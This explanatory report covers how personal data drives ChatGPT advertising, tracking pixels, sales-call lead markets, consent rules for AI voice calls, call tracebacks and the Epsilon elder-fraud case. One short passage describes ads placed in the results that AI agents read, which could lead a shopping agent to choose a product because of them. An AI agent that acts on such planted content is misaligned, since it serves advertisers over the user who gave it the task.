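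These accounts are compatible if the current conversation does most of the work and personalisation adjusts the result:

| Data about the user | What is known about its use | Date and place |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | OpenAI uses it, even with personalisation off | From the US launch in February 2026; still so in October |
| Past chats and responses to advertisements | OpenAI may use them for personalised advertisements | OpenAI's documents in May 2026, early in the expansion beyond the US |
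| Facts saved in ChatGPT's memory | Unclear | No date or country established |
| Email address, phone number or Android advertising ID on an advertiser's list | Advertisers can use it to include or exclude people, or to change a bid | October 2026 |
| Visits to advertisers' websites | OpenAI can receive them and link them to an account | September 2026, seen in Chrome on Android |

ChatGPT's memory stores facts about a user between conversations. Permission to use "past chats" might or might not cover a saved note that Ruth cooks for a diabetic. If it does, deleting the original chat may not stop the note from affecting the ads she sees, and she would have to delete the note as well.

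Where an advertisement was shown matters because OpenAI introduced advertising country by country. After the United States, it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by October the programme had reached 89 countries. Terms written for the American pilot may not apply in Germany, for example, because privacy laws and the choices OpenAI offers can differ.

OpenAI has promised since the launch that conversations will stay private. On its sales page for advertisers, it also promotes the "richer context" that people share in ChatGPT as a way to go beyond keywords. Both statements can be true if "private" means only that advertisers do not receive the conversations. OpenAI could still use them in its advertising system, and the news site 404 Media has reported that OpenAI's contractors review some users' prompts.

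### What a test advertiser account revealed

An outsider can learn what an advertising platform sells by buying advertisements on it. Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, ran two advertisements in ChatGPT in October 2026. Both warned that people hired by OpenAI read users' chats, and linked to an article about this. As a context hint, 404 Media described people asking about privacy or current technology.

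The account also offered customer-list targeting by email address, phone number or Android advertising ID. Cox did not try this, and says in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026) that the test used nobody's personal data. The test therefore shows that OpenAI sold this kind of targeting to almost anyone, but not how accurately the matching works or how many advertisers use it.

A list must be large before an advertiser can use it to choose who sees an advertisement. Cox describes the minimum as 25,000 entries in the uploaded file, while OpenAI's spokesperson told him that it was 25,000 matched users. The difference matters because many people on a list will have no ChatGPT account, or will use another email address. If 40 per cent of entries matched, an advertiser would need a list of

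25,000 / 0.40 = 62,500 people.

Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people.

The minimum stops a company from aiming a campaign at Ruth alone. It does little to protect her from a campaign aimed at likely diabetics, because a broker can easily supply a list long enough to meet the minimum. If Ruth clicked on an advertisement shown only to people on the list, she would reveal that she is on it, just as she would with a segment.

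OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that being on a list does not by itself cause an advertisement to appear. An advertiser can also use a list to adjust its bids. Suppose the meal-kit company in the earlier auction normally bids $2, so its result is 1.6 and it loses to the supermarket's 2.0. If it bids $3 for people on its list, which includes Ruth, it wins when she asks about lunch but loses when an unlisted neighbour types the same words. Ruth's question and her place on the list were both necessary, so naming either as the only reason would be misleading.

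The advertiser is the best source of evidence about an uploaded list because it probably still has a copy, whereas OpenAI says it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours. Ruth can send the advertiser an access request asking whether it holds her email address, where it got the address, and whether it sent the address to OpenAI. If she uses a different address for each company she deals with, the one on the list will also show which company passed it on.

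OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) said that advertisers could measure their campaigns without receiving conversations or personal details. Customer-list targeting does not break that promise, because the advertiser sends personal details to OpenAI, which users may not expect. The advertiser can upload the details as plain text or in hashed form. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked whether it hashes plain-text details itself, as Meta does.

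OpenAI also shares data to advertise its own products. According to a help page, the company gives social networks and large advertising platforms cookie IDs, internet addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers, but not conversations. This is one possible reason Ruth might see an advertisement for a ChatGPT subscription on a social network.

### A tracking identifier on other websites

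Companies that advertise in ChatGPT can put OpenAI's tracking pixel on their own websites to find out whether the advertisements lead to sales. A security researcher recorded what this code sends (Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*). It works like this:

1. When someone visits ChatGPT, the browser creates a random identifier. OpenAI's server returns a signed message that ties it to the person's account.
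2. OpenAI stores the identifier on the device in a cookie named `__obi`, which lasts for a year.
3. When the person visits an advertiser's website that has the pixel, the browser sends the same identifier back to OpenAI, along with data about the page.

The browser sends the cookie when it requests the pixel's code, before any of that code runs, so a website cannot prevent this by changing what the code does.

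Twelve commercial websites, including Wayfair, HelloFresh and Coursera, sent OpenAI the same identifier from Buchodi's own phone. Several months of wider traffic contained 936 advertisers' pixels. Of 30 identifiers in that traffic, 12 appeared under more than one advertiser. Logged-out people also get an identifier, which stayed the same on a device for at least 27 days.

The pixel can also collect an email address or phone number to identify the visitor, taking it from a form, from text on the page or from the website's other tracking tools. It hashes email addresses, phone numbers and names before sending them, but sends postcodes and cities as plain text. The automatic version of this feature was on for 638 (72 per cent) of the 881 pixels whose setting Buchodi could see, including those of every credit and lending advertiser.

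To keep out sensitive details, OpenAI's pixel skips form fields for medical history, diagnoses and Social Security numbers, and removes the part of a web address that often contains search terms. It keeps the rest of the address, though, and some of the addresses that reached OpenAI named a medical condition or led to a service for people in debt. If Ruth's pharmacy used the pixel and she visited a page whose address ended in "diabetes/test-strips", the address could still suggest that she has diabetes, even though the pixel skips the diagnosis field.

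OpenAI's cookie policy lists `__obi` as an analytics cookie, which it says helps the company understand how its services perform. Users make separate choices about analytics and marketing. Every signed message Buchodi decoded recorded consent to analytics, which suggests someone who refused marketing but accepted analytics would still get the cookie. Buchodi asked OpenAI whether this was true and why it classified the cookie as analytics. OpenAI's support team replied but answered neither question.

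Buchodi's recordings show that OpenAI receives the data and can connect it to an account, but not how OpenAI uses it. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI uses its pixel to measure and optimise campaigns. Optimising can mean learning which people tend to buy and showing them more advertisements, so Ruth's visit to a meal-kit website could have affected the advertisements she saw in ChatGPT.

Buchodi observed the `__obi` cookie in Chrome on Android and did not test Chrome on a computer. Browsers on iPhones block cookies of this kind. Only about one ChatGPT session in five set the cookie, so an investigator can conclude very little from not finding it after a single visit.

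### Advertisements and sensitive topics

When ChatGPT began showing advertisements, OpenAI's rules kept them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. By August, OpenAI allowed some advertisements for health and financial products, and it had changed its rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

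A rule about which products companies may advertise is different from a rule about which conversations may carry advertising. For example, an advertisement for a health product beside a recipe may be within the rules, while an advertisement for shoes beside a question about insulin might break them. To show a breach, an investigator needs the advertisement, the conversation and the rules in force on the day the advertisement was shown.

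The system also has to recognise a sensitive conversation. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, a critique of the advertising plans from NYU Stern, asks how a model could do this reliably among billions of personal questions. Ruth's request for lunch ideas would probably pass as ordinary, since it does not mention illness. But if past chats affect which advertisements she sees, the system could use her earlier question about diabetics to choose one for the lunch conversation. Only keeping advertisements out of health conversations would not prevent this. OpenAI would also have to stop the earlier chat from influencing the choice.

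### An audit of who sees ChatGPT's advertisements

One account's settings and traffic cannot show whether ChatGPT treats groups of people differently. To test this, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran a sock-puppet audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026. They created 91 accounts to represent Americans of different incomes and ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. Using 335 prompts, they held about 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

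That is about one advertisement for every 35 conversations, compared with one for every four commercial queries in SE Ranking's test. SE Ranking chose prompts from people who might want to buy something, so the gap does not show that advertising became nine times as common.

The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product. Retailers and companies in the information sector accounted for about 57 per cent of them.

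Accounts that represented poorer areas were more likely to see advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) This seems a tiny effect, but it compounds. For a difference of $50,000, the odds are multiplied by

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an account for a poorer area was shown advertisements in 4 per cent of its conversations, an account for an area with a median income $50,000 higher would be shown them in about 1.5 per cent.

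Rounding makes this estimate less precise than it looks. An odds ratio published as 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, so the multiplier for a $50,000 difference in income could be anything from 0.28 to 0.47. The calculation also assumes that each extra $1,000 has the same effect at every level of income.

The audit does not show that OpenAI or its advertisers aimed at poorer people, because the accounts differed in more than income. For example, a company might advertise only in regions where it has shops, and those regions might be poorer than average. The auction could produce the same pattern if advertisers with small budgets bid in cheaper areas. Communicate Online also lists differences in the accounts' conversations as a possible explanation, and stresses that the researchers could not determine the cause.

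The number of accounts matters as much as the number of conversations. An account that represents a poor area does so in all its conversations, so 1,000 more chats from it add little information about other poor areas. With only 91 accounts, a few unusual ones could skew the result. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and advertising, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

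A model could also introduce a difference that nobody intended. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o rated how well an advertisement fitted a query. The researchers changed only a phrase about the person's gender, race or age, and repeated each rating ten times. GPT-4o rated an advertisement for engineering jobs a fair or good match all ten times when the query mentioned a man, but only three times when it mentioned a woman. It rated an advertisement for nursing jobs fair all ten times for a woman and bad all ten times for a man. The researchers picked these examples because the differences were large, and nothing shows that ChatGPT's advertising system uses GPT-4o. Still, a system that relies on a model to judge relevance could show women fewer advertisements for engineering jobs even if every employer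 wanted to reach both men and women.

To narrow down the cause, an audit should change one thing at a time. Every account would use the same prompts at the same times from the same place, and differ only in the sign of income. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, used the price of the device as a stand-in for income. A researcher can swap a cheap phone for an expensive one without moving the account to another neighbourhood. But a phone's price may be a poor guide to its owner's income, and the phone itself might explain a difference in the advertisements, since some advertisers sell apps or accessories for particular models.

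Customer-list targeting is harder to audit because it requires a list of 25,000 users, and few researchers have that many consenting ChatGPT users. Exclusion lists can be shorter, so researchers could buy an advertisement, upload the addresses of half their test accounts as an exclusion list, and see whether the advertisement appeared only to the other half. This would take a great many chats, because there is only one advertisement in 35 conversations, and far fewer from any single advertiser.

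These results go out of date quickly. The audit recorded 191 advertisers, but OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that tens of thousands were using the platform by 31 August. In September OpenAI opened ChatGPT's advertising to Amazon's advertisers, according to Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026). In October OpenAI introduced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

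### How other AI companies use advertising

An investigator who knows how ChatGPT works cannot assume that another chatbot works the same way. Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official documents as of May 2026:

| Service | Advertising in the service | What the company says about data or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Above, below and in some countries within the summary | Existing search campaigns and auction signals apply |
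| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation in a session can trigger an advertisement |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed | Conversations may personalise advertisements across Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Product listings, which advertisers cannot pay to enter | Software ranks the products |
| Anthropic's Claude | None | Advertisers do not influence answers |

With Meta, the chat and the advertisement may appear in different places. Ruth could ask Meta AI about diabetic breakfasts, see no advertising there, and then see an advertisement for meal kits in her Instagram feed a week later. If she looked only at what she had done on Instagram, she would miss the chat, which is the most likely source. The delay also makes the link harder to prove, because by then she may have visited other websites that share data with Meta.

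Fortune reported that in January 2026 Google was running advertisements in AI Overviews but not in its Gemini chatbot app. In May, Qiu and Mei found no official documents describing paid advertising in Gemini. SE Ranking's test found advertisements in AI Mode, a conversational version of Google's search engine, about as often as in ChatGPT. A complaint about "Google's AI" therefore needs to name the product.

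Anthropic has said that Claude will remain free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no product placements that the user did not ask for. Users can easily check for sponsored links. Verifying that no commercial interest affects an answer is much harder, for Claude or any other chatbot, since a model's answers can be biased towards a brand simply because its training data was.

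Smaller chatbots often rely on outside companies to supply their advertisements, and it can be hard to find out which company supplied a particular one. The Capitol Forum, an investigative news service, received 11 advertisements while using a chatbot called DeepAI. The chatbot's founder confirmed working with two advertising networks, Koah and Thrad, "and others". But he said Thrad had not served the 11 advertisements, and Koah said it hadn't either. Thrad's partnership with DeepAI lets outside bidders compete for the space, so a single advertisement can involve a chatbot, a network and a bidder. Screenshots cannot settle such a dispute, but a recording of network traffic while the advertisement loads would at least show which company's server delivered it.

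ChatGPT is beginning to use more intermediaries too. OpenAI has signed deals with the advertising-technology companies Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers can set budgets, place bids and upload advertisements through those companies' software, so those companies may have campaign records that Ruth would not think to ask for.

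Some advertisements may never reach a person's screen. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines software services that put advertisements in the results they return to AI agents. If Ruth asks an agent to order her father's groceries, it could read one of these advertisements and choose a product because of it. To find that out, she would need the agent's record of what it read, since her screen would show only the order.

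## Tracing a sales call back to the data behind it

A caller who gives her name as Megan offers Ruth an insurance plan that covers diabetes supplies and says Ruth asked for a quote. Ruth remembers only filling in a form for a free diabetic cookbook. The call centre may have bought the lead from that form, Megan may be lying about the request, or someone who used to have Ruth's phone number may have asked for the quote. Megan may also be an AI voice agent, software that holds a spoken conversation. An investigator can trace the lead from the form to the call centre, and separately trace the call back through the phone network.

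### How a web form becomes a sales call

A phone number usually passes through four steps:

1. A quiz or quote form collects it, along with a click that the website treats as consent to calls.
2. The lead seller may match the number to a broker's file and add predicted traits, such as income.
3. The seller offers the record to several buyers, often in an automated auction. Bidders commonly see part of the record first and get the phone number only if they win.
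4. A buyer rings the person, hands the number to a call centre, or resells it.

A predicted trait could raise the price of a lead at the third step. Suppose a call centre earns $100 per sale and sells to two in every 100 leads, so each lead is worth $2 before wages. If three in every 100 leads with a certain predicted trait buy, each of those leads is worth $3, and the centre could pay up to $1 more for it. The trait has to add information that isn't already on the form. Ruth's lead is already marked "interested in diabetes supplies", so a diabetes score would add little, but the centre might be able to use her predicted income to work out which plan she can afford.

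The trait could also change the script. Megan's screen might suggest a cheaper plan for someone with a low predicted income, and an AI agent could receive the same prediction in its instructions.

Companies could plausibly use AI predictions to decide whom to ring or what to say, but the evidence that they do is weak. Acxiom's files listed insurers among the companies that received its data, but that doesn't show that any insurer used predictions in these ways. US complaint figures don't record what the caller knew, so they aren't evidence that AI-inferred traits drive telemarketing. An investigator who suspects that a call relied on a prediction should ask the call centre for every data field in the lead as it was received, and ask the lead's seller what it charges for leads with and without each field.

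### From a quote form to a $45 million settlement

MediaAlpha, a company in Los Angeles, ran websites that claimed to provide health insurance quotes, and sold the details people entered to telemarketers. In 2024 it sold about 119 million leads, according to the FTC.

The FTC alleged that MediaAlpha drew people in with web addresses such as ObamacarePlans.com, which suggested a link to the government. Actors and celebrities promoted a government "Health Insurance Give Back Program" that did not exist. A doctor paid by the company appeared in scripted news segments about health plans for a dollar a day.

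MediaAlpha then allegedly auctioned people's details to telemarketers and other lead sellers, and used them for its own telemarketing, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Takes Aim at Online Lead Generator*. Many of the people called had put their numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, a government list of people who don't want sales calls. The callers rarely had the cheap, comprehensive insurance that the websites had promised.

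In August 2025 MediaAlpha agreed to pay $45 million, which the FTC will use for refunds. The settlement also requires the company to get people's express informed consent before it collects or sells their information, and to monitor the partners that buy from it. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

The payment comes to 38 cents for each of the 119 million leads MediaAlpha sold in 2024. This is only a rough guide to the penalty, because the FTC didn't say in its announcement how many of those leads came from misleading pages or how many years the conduct lasted. The number of people the leads cover is also unknown. If MediaAlpha sold each person's details to five buyers and counted each sale as a lead, it would be about 24 million.

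The FTC announced a $100 million settlement with Assurance IQ at the same time as its MediaAlpha case. Assurance sold health plans by phone, and its agents allegedly told people that the plans covered pre-existing conditions when they didn't. The FTC didn't say in the announcement that Assurance bought leads from MediaAlpha, so an investigator can't assume that Assurance's calls came from MediaAlpha's leads.

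### When a sales call needs consent

The main US law on these calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, explains in its *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) that the law bans calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has consented or an exception applies, such as an emergency. A human telemarketer who dials by hand doesn't need this consent, but generally has to avoid numbers on the Do Not Call Registry.

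It therefore matters whether Megan is a person. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling applies even if a live agent is on the line and controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). A company can still use an AI agent to sell insurance, but under the FCC's rules it first needs written consent from the person it calls.

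Several later decisions changed what counts as consent and how people can withdraw it:

| Date | Decision | What it means for an AI sales call |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A federal appeals court struck down the one-to-one consent rule | One click can still cover many companies |
| February 2026 | Another appeals court ruled that the Act does not require written consent | Spoken consent can be enough under the Act in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas |
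| November 2026 | New FCC rules on opting out took effect | Opting out of one marketing call ends consent to all marketing calls from that caller |

The one-to-one rule would have required websites to get separate consent for each company that wanted to call, and would have limited the calls to matters related to what the person was doing on the site. Without it, a form can ask for consent to calls from a website's "partners". Telecompetitor's *11th Circuit, FCC Put One-to-One Robocall Rule On Hold* describes how lead sellers resell these consents, and a single consent can lead to hundreds or thousands of calls.

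The Insurance Marketing Coalition challenged the rule before it took effect, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed that the FCC had exceeded its powers. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC’s TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule* reports that, in the court's view, a person consents by stating "clearly and unmistakably" that they are willing to receive the call. The court did not decide that every vague consent box is enough, so Ruth could still argue that agreeing to calls about a cookbook was not a clear statement that she would accept calls about insurance.

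The second ruling, the Fifth Circuit's *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*, binds federal trial courts in only three states, according to Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*. The FTC enforces a separate telemarketing rule, and its *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) describes sales robocalls as illegal without written permission. A company in Texas that relies on spoken consent could therefore still have trouble with the FTC.

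The FCC's November 2026 rules cover how people withdraw consent, according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rules do not bring back one-to-one consent. Callers can now choose a single opt-out method, such as a website or a key press, if they disclose it clearly. Ruth should note the opt-out method Megan gives, because another method may not count. Opting out also binds only that caller, so every other company that bought her lead can keep calling.

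Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, has asked the FCC to let political callers ring mobile phones with recorded or AI voices without prior consent. The petition was still pending in October 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

Britain has had something close to one-to-one consent for automated calls since 2003. Its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations require a person to have told the caller that they consent to its automated marketing calls, so a box that mentions only unnamed "partners" is generally not enough. The Information Commissioner's Office fines companies that break these rules, and a 2025 law raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An investigator in Britain can start by checking whether the form named the caller, but in the United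 States a form that didn't may still have produced valid consent.

### Following the consent record to the form

While Megan is on the line, Ruth should ask which company she is calling for and where it got the number, and request a copy of the consent. If the voice is artificial or recorded, the law requires the message to identify the caller at the start and to give a phone number or address. Ruth should write down the time of the call, the number on her screen and the words Megan used, and keep any voicemail.

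A caller's explanation of why they are calling may be false. The FTC alleged that Citizens Disability, a company that helps people claim disability benefits, misrepresented its calls as responses to people's inquiries. The company paid a $1 million penalty over tens of millions of allegedly illegal calls.

A useful consent record contains the phone number, the date and time, the address of the web page, the visitor's internet address and the exact wording on the screen. Each of these can be checked, and each can mislead:

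| Entry in the record | What to check it against | Another explanation for a match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The date Ruth got the number | The previous holder gave the consent |
| Date and time | Her browser history and email | A relative filled in the form on another device |
| Web page | A copy of the page saved at the time | The site showed visitors different versions |
| Internet address | Her provider's records | Someone else used her router |
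| Wording | The name of the company that called | The form listed it only among hundreds of "partners" |

Reused phone numbers cause enough trouble that the FCC set up a database where callers can check whether a number may have been reassigned. If Ruth got her number last year and the consent dates from three years ago, the caller's record is genuine, but the consent came from someone who had the number before her.

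If the caller refuses to share the record, Ruth can send it an access request if her state gives her that right. The Act also lets people sue a company that breaks the Do Not Call rules by calling them at least twice within twelve months. A lawsuit can force the company to produce the consent record and the invoice for the lead. The invoice is often the better evidence because it names the company that sold the lead, which can then say where it got the record.

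An investigator can also test the form with 20 new phone numbers, submitting ten of them separately and keeping the other ten off every form. Calls to the first ten show who buys leads from the website. Calls to the other ten show how many calls new numbers get anyway, from people who misdial or are looking for the previous holder. The test shows what the website does now, and its buyers may have changed since Ruth filled in the form.

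### What caller ID can and cannot prove

The number on Ruth's screen may not be the caller's. Faking it is known as spoofing, and American phone companies try to detect it with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature, and companies further along can check that nobody has altered it. The signature includes a grade:

- **A** means that the company knows its customer and the customer has the right to use the number.
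- **B** means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number.
- **C** means that it can't vouch for either, for example because the call came from abroad.

A telemarketer that calls from its own number can get an A on every call even if it has no consent from anyone, so an A doesn't mean that the call is lawful.

The grade can also be wrong. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, Steve Kramer sent voters a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom gave the calls an A, although the caller ID showed the number of someone who had nothing to do with them. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but reported that neither it nor the Attorney General collected any penalties under the call law that year.

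Many calls have no signature. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, reports that the largest carriers signed 85 per cent of the traffic between them in 2025. TNS's *SIM Boxing and Other Evolving Tactics Exploit Non-IP Traffic* gives a figure of 21 per cent for calls from smaller carriers. Older equipment is one reason, because signatures travel only over internet-based connections. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of fraud.

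### Tracing the call from company to company

A call may pass through several phone companies on its way to Ruth, and each one knows only which company handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, traces the call backwards. It starts with Ruth's provider, which looks up the company that handed it the call and enters the answer in a shared system. That company then does the same, and so on until the trace reaches the company whose customer placed the call or can go no further. Since January 2024, each company has had 24 hours to answer.

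Ruth can't order a traceback herself. Requests come mainly from phone companies, call-blocking services, law enforcement and businesses that callers have impersonated. She can complain to the FCC, the FTC or her state's attorney general and include the exact time of the call, which the phone companies need to find the call in their records.

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) ran 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, averaging 4.9 steps each. In 69 per cent of completed tracebacks, the company at the start of the chain warned or cut off its customer, down from 84 per cent in 2023.

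That 69 per cent covers only the tracebacks that reached the start of the chain. The group doesn't give the share it completed. If it completed 80 per cent, the caller got a warning or lost service in only 55 per cent of all tracebacks. Long chains make failure more likely. If each of five companies has a 95 per cent chance of giving a usable answer, all five will give one only 77 per cent of the time. In 2024, 77 companies failed to respond to three or more requests, and the group reports that more companies now say they can't find the call on their networks.

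A call's signature can shorten the search by identifying the company that signed it, but the call may not have begun with that company. The company at the start of the chain had signed the call in 65 per cent of 2025 tracebacks, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. In about 1,000 others, a company further along the chain had added an A or B grade for a customer it may have known little about.

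The location of the first company can also mislead. About half of tracebacks ended abroad in 2020 and fewer than one in ten did in 2025, but the callers didn't necessarily move to the United States. Companies report their own location, and USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025) describes criminals switching from foreign internet phone companies to SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and place calls through American mobile networks. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted in November 2026 to stop several Chinese telecom firms from getting US phone numbers directly. A caller abroad could still rent numbers from a US company.

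Even a complete traceback identifies only the customer whose account or system the call came from. In about 7 per cent of completed tracebacks in 2024, the phone company said that someone had broken into its customer's account or system. If the customer did place the call, an investigator still has to ask where it bought Ruth's number.

### How many unwanted calls there are

Published totals range from thousands to billions because they measure different things. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates the number of robocalls nationwide, and Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives YouMail's total for 2025. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports a narrower count. The FTC and FCC count complaints.

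| Source | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecompetitor | 2025 | 52.5 billion | All robocalls, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders |
| Megaw | 2025 | 29.6 billion | Scam robocalls and scam texts |
| FTC | Year to September 2025 | 2.6 million | Complaints, which the FTC does not verify |
| FCC | 2024 | 73,028 | Complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry |

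Subtracting the second figure from the first doesn't give the number of honest robocalls, because the second figure includes texts. The FCC also publishes totals for three other kinds of violation, but adding them up would overstate the number of complaints, since the FCC may count one complaint up to three times.

Complaints are a poor guide to the number of calls. In a press release about its latest figures, the FTC wrote that unwanted calls were about 48 per cent lower than in 2021, but that figure is the fall in complaints. YouMail's estimate of robocalls stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year over the same period. People may have stopped reporting calls, or software may have blocked more of them before the phone rang. Complaints about robocalls then rose by 46 per cent in the year to September 2025, to 1.6 million, while YouMail's estimate hardly changed. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers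 Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a similar rate.

Sales calls are so numerous partly because they cost so little. Wholesale rates to American mobile phones are below a cent a minute, and some phone companies bill in six-second steps, so a million six-second calls would cost less than $1,000. Calls that people answer last longer and cost more, but a company selling something many people want can still afford to call numbers at random, so Megan may have reached Ruth by chance.

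None of these totals shows how many calls use AI voices. The FTC sorts complaints into robocalls, live callers and calls of an unreported type. If Ruth mistook an AI agent for a person, her complaint would count as a live call, so better AI voices could reduce the number of robocall complaints. The FCC's report describes scam robocalls that use AI to imitate a real conversation as a worrying trend, but gives no number for them.

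Researchers could estimate the share of calls that use AI voices by recording calls to a random sample of consenting people and then checking whether each voice was AI-generated. Listening alone would not be enough, because some AI voices pass for human and some call-centre workers can sound like AI when they read from a script. The best evidence would be the calling company's records, such as its contract with a voice software supplier and the log of the call.

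## Tracing a scam back to the data behind it

A man rings Ruth, offers her a free glucose monitor and asks for her insurance number. He may have bought a list of likely diabetics, used a stolen customer file, or made the same offer to everyone he rang. Ruth can't find out through a data access request if he hides his identity. Investigators usually trace a fraudster's data through records kept by someone else, such as the broker that sold it.

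### Evidence from strong to weak

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict, guilty plea or formal admission | A named company supplied data to a fraud scheme | Whether the scheme chose a particular victim from that data |
| Orders, emails and files from inside a company | Who received which names, and when | Whether the fraudster had the same names from another seller |
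| A detail that only one company held | Whose data the fraudster had | How the data left that company |
| A natural experiment | Whether fraud falls when less data circulates | Where the data in any one case came from |
| The victim's own guess | Which companies to ask first | Almost everything else |

A natural experiment uses an event that researchers did not arrange, such as a new rule, which affected some people more than others.

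Victims tend to suspect the last company they dealt with. Ruth blames the cookbook form because she filled it in a few days before the call. But if scammers ring her once a fortnight on average, she has about a 40 per cent chance of a scam call in the week after she fills in any form, even one unconnected to the calls.

Court documents also differ in strength as evidence. An indictment contains allegations, while a guilty plea is an admission. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge, suspend it while the company pays and reforms, and then drop it. The company usually admits the facts but is not convicted.

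### How Epsilon chose people for fraudsters

The best-proved link between predictive profiles and fraud involves three American companies that supplied names to the senders of fraudulent letters. The largest, Epsilon, supplied data to about 2,000 clients at any time. Its Direct to Consumer Unit, which served companies that sold by post, brought in about 1 per cent of its revenue, according to the charge in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Epsilon Data Management, LLC* (2021).

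Some of the unit's clients sent letters saying that the recipient had won a fortune and only had to pay a small fee to collect it. Others wrote claiming to be psychics who had had a vision about the recipient. The same letter went to thousands of people, many of them elderly, and those who paid got nothing of value. Epsilon's staff called the senders "opportunistic" and their targets "opportunity seekers".

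Epsilon found new targets in four steps:

1. The client gave Epsilon its customer records. For a fraudster, these were records of people who had already sent money.
2. Epsilon's software analysed those people's transactions together with records from other clients, mainly ones in the same line of business.
3. It picked out other people who were likely to respond, and Epsilon sold the client their names and addresses.
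4. Some of them paid. They became part of the client's records, which Epsilon could use to build the next list.

The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Robert Reger and David Lytle* (2022) explains that new clients generally had to share their records as well as pay. That requirement brought fraud victims' details into a database covering 100 million households.

The software predicted who would answer a letter, so when the letter was a fraud, it picked out likely victims without having to identify anyone as confused or gullible. Its predictions also drew on data from honest clients, including charities with many elderly supporters. Suppose Ruth's father posts small cheques to two charities and once bought a lucky coin from a catalogue. If many people who paid the "psychics" had done the same, he could end up on a fraudster's list without ever answering a fraudulent letter.

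Shutting down a scheme did not remove its victims from the data. In November 2014 a federal court ordered one of Epsilon's astrology clients to stop committing mail fraud. Eleven months later an Epsilon employee offered to build a prospective client a list of that scheme's victims, and in February 2016 two employees worked on another model that used the victims' data.

Epsilon's staff had plenty of warning about a prize-letter client that joined in April 2017. The client used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox, and it claimed more than 178,000 customers even though it had registered its name within the previous 60 days. An employee wrote, "We have to be careful, but I think they will mail aggressively." Epsilon sold the client 5,000 names in May and another 24,000 that summer.

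### The settlement, the convictions and one client's victims

In January 2021 Epsilon entered a deferred prosecution agreement and admitted that the unit had knowingly sold lists to fraudsters between 2008 and 2017. The lists covered more than 30 million consumers. Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, according to the Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

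Epsilon sold data on 30 million people, most of whom probably never sent any money. By 2024 the compensation fund had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 victims, or about $600 each. That count leaves out victims whose losses investigators could not establish, because the fund does not pay them.

A jury convicted two former Epsilon employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, in 2024. The court sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four. The Justice Department's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data* reports that witnesses included a list broker and two clients who had run mail frauds, all of whom had pleaded guilty. A third Epsilon manager had pleaded guilty in 2018.

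Both men appealed. *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* (Konieczny, 2026) reports that the judges questioned the government's conspiracy case at a hearing in January 2026. Readers who rely on the convictions may want to check how the appeal ended, but Epsilon's own admissions do not depend on the outcome.

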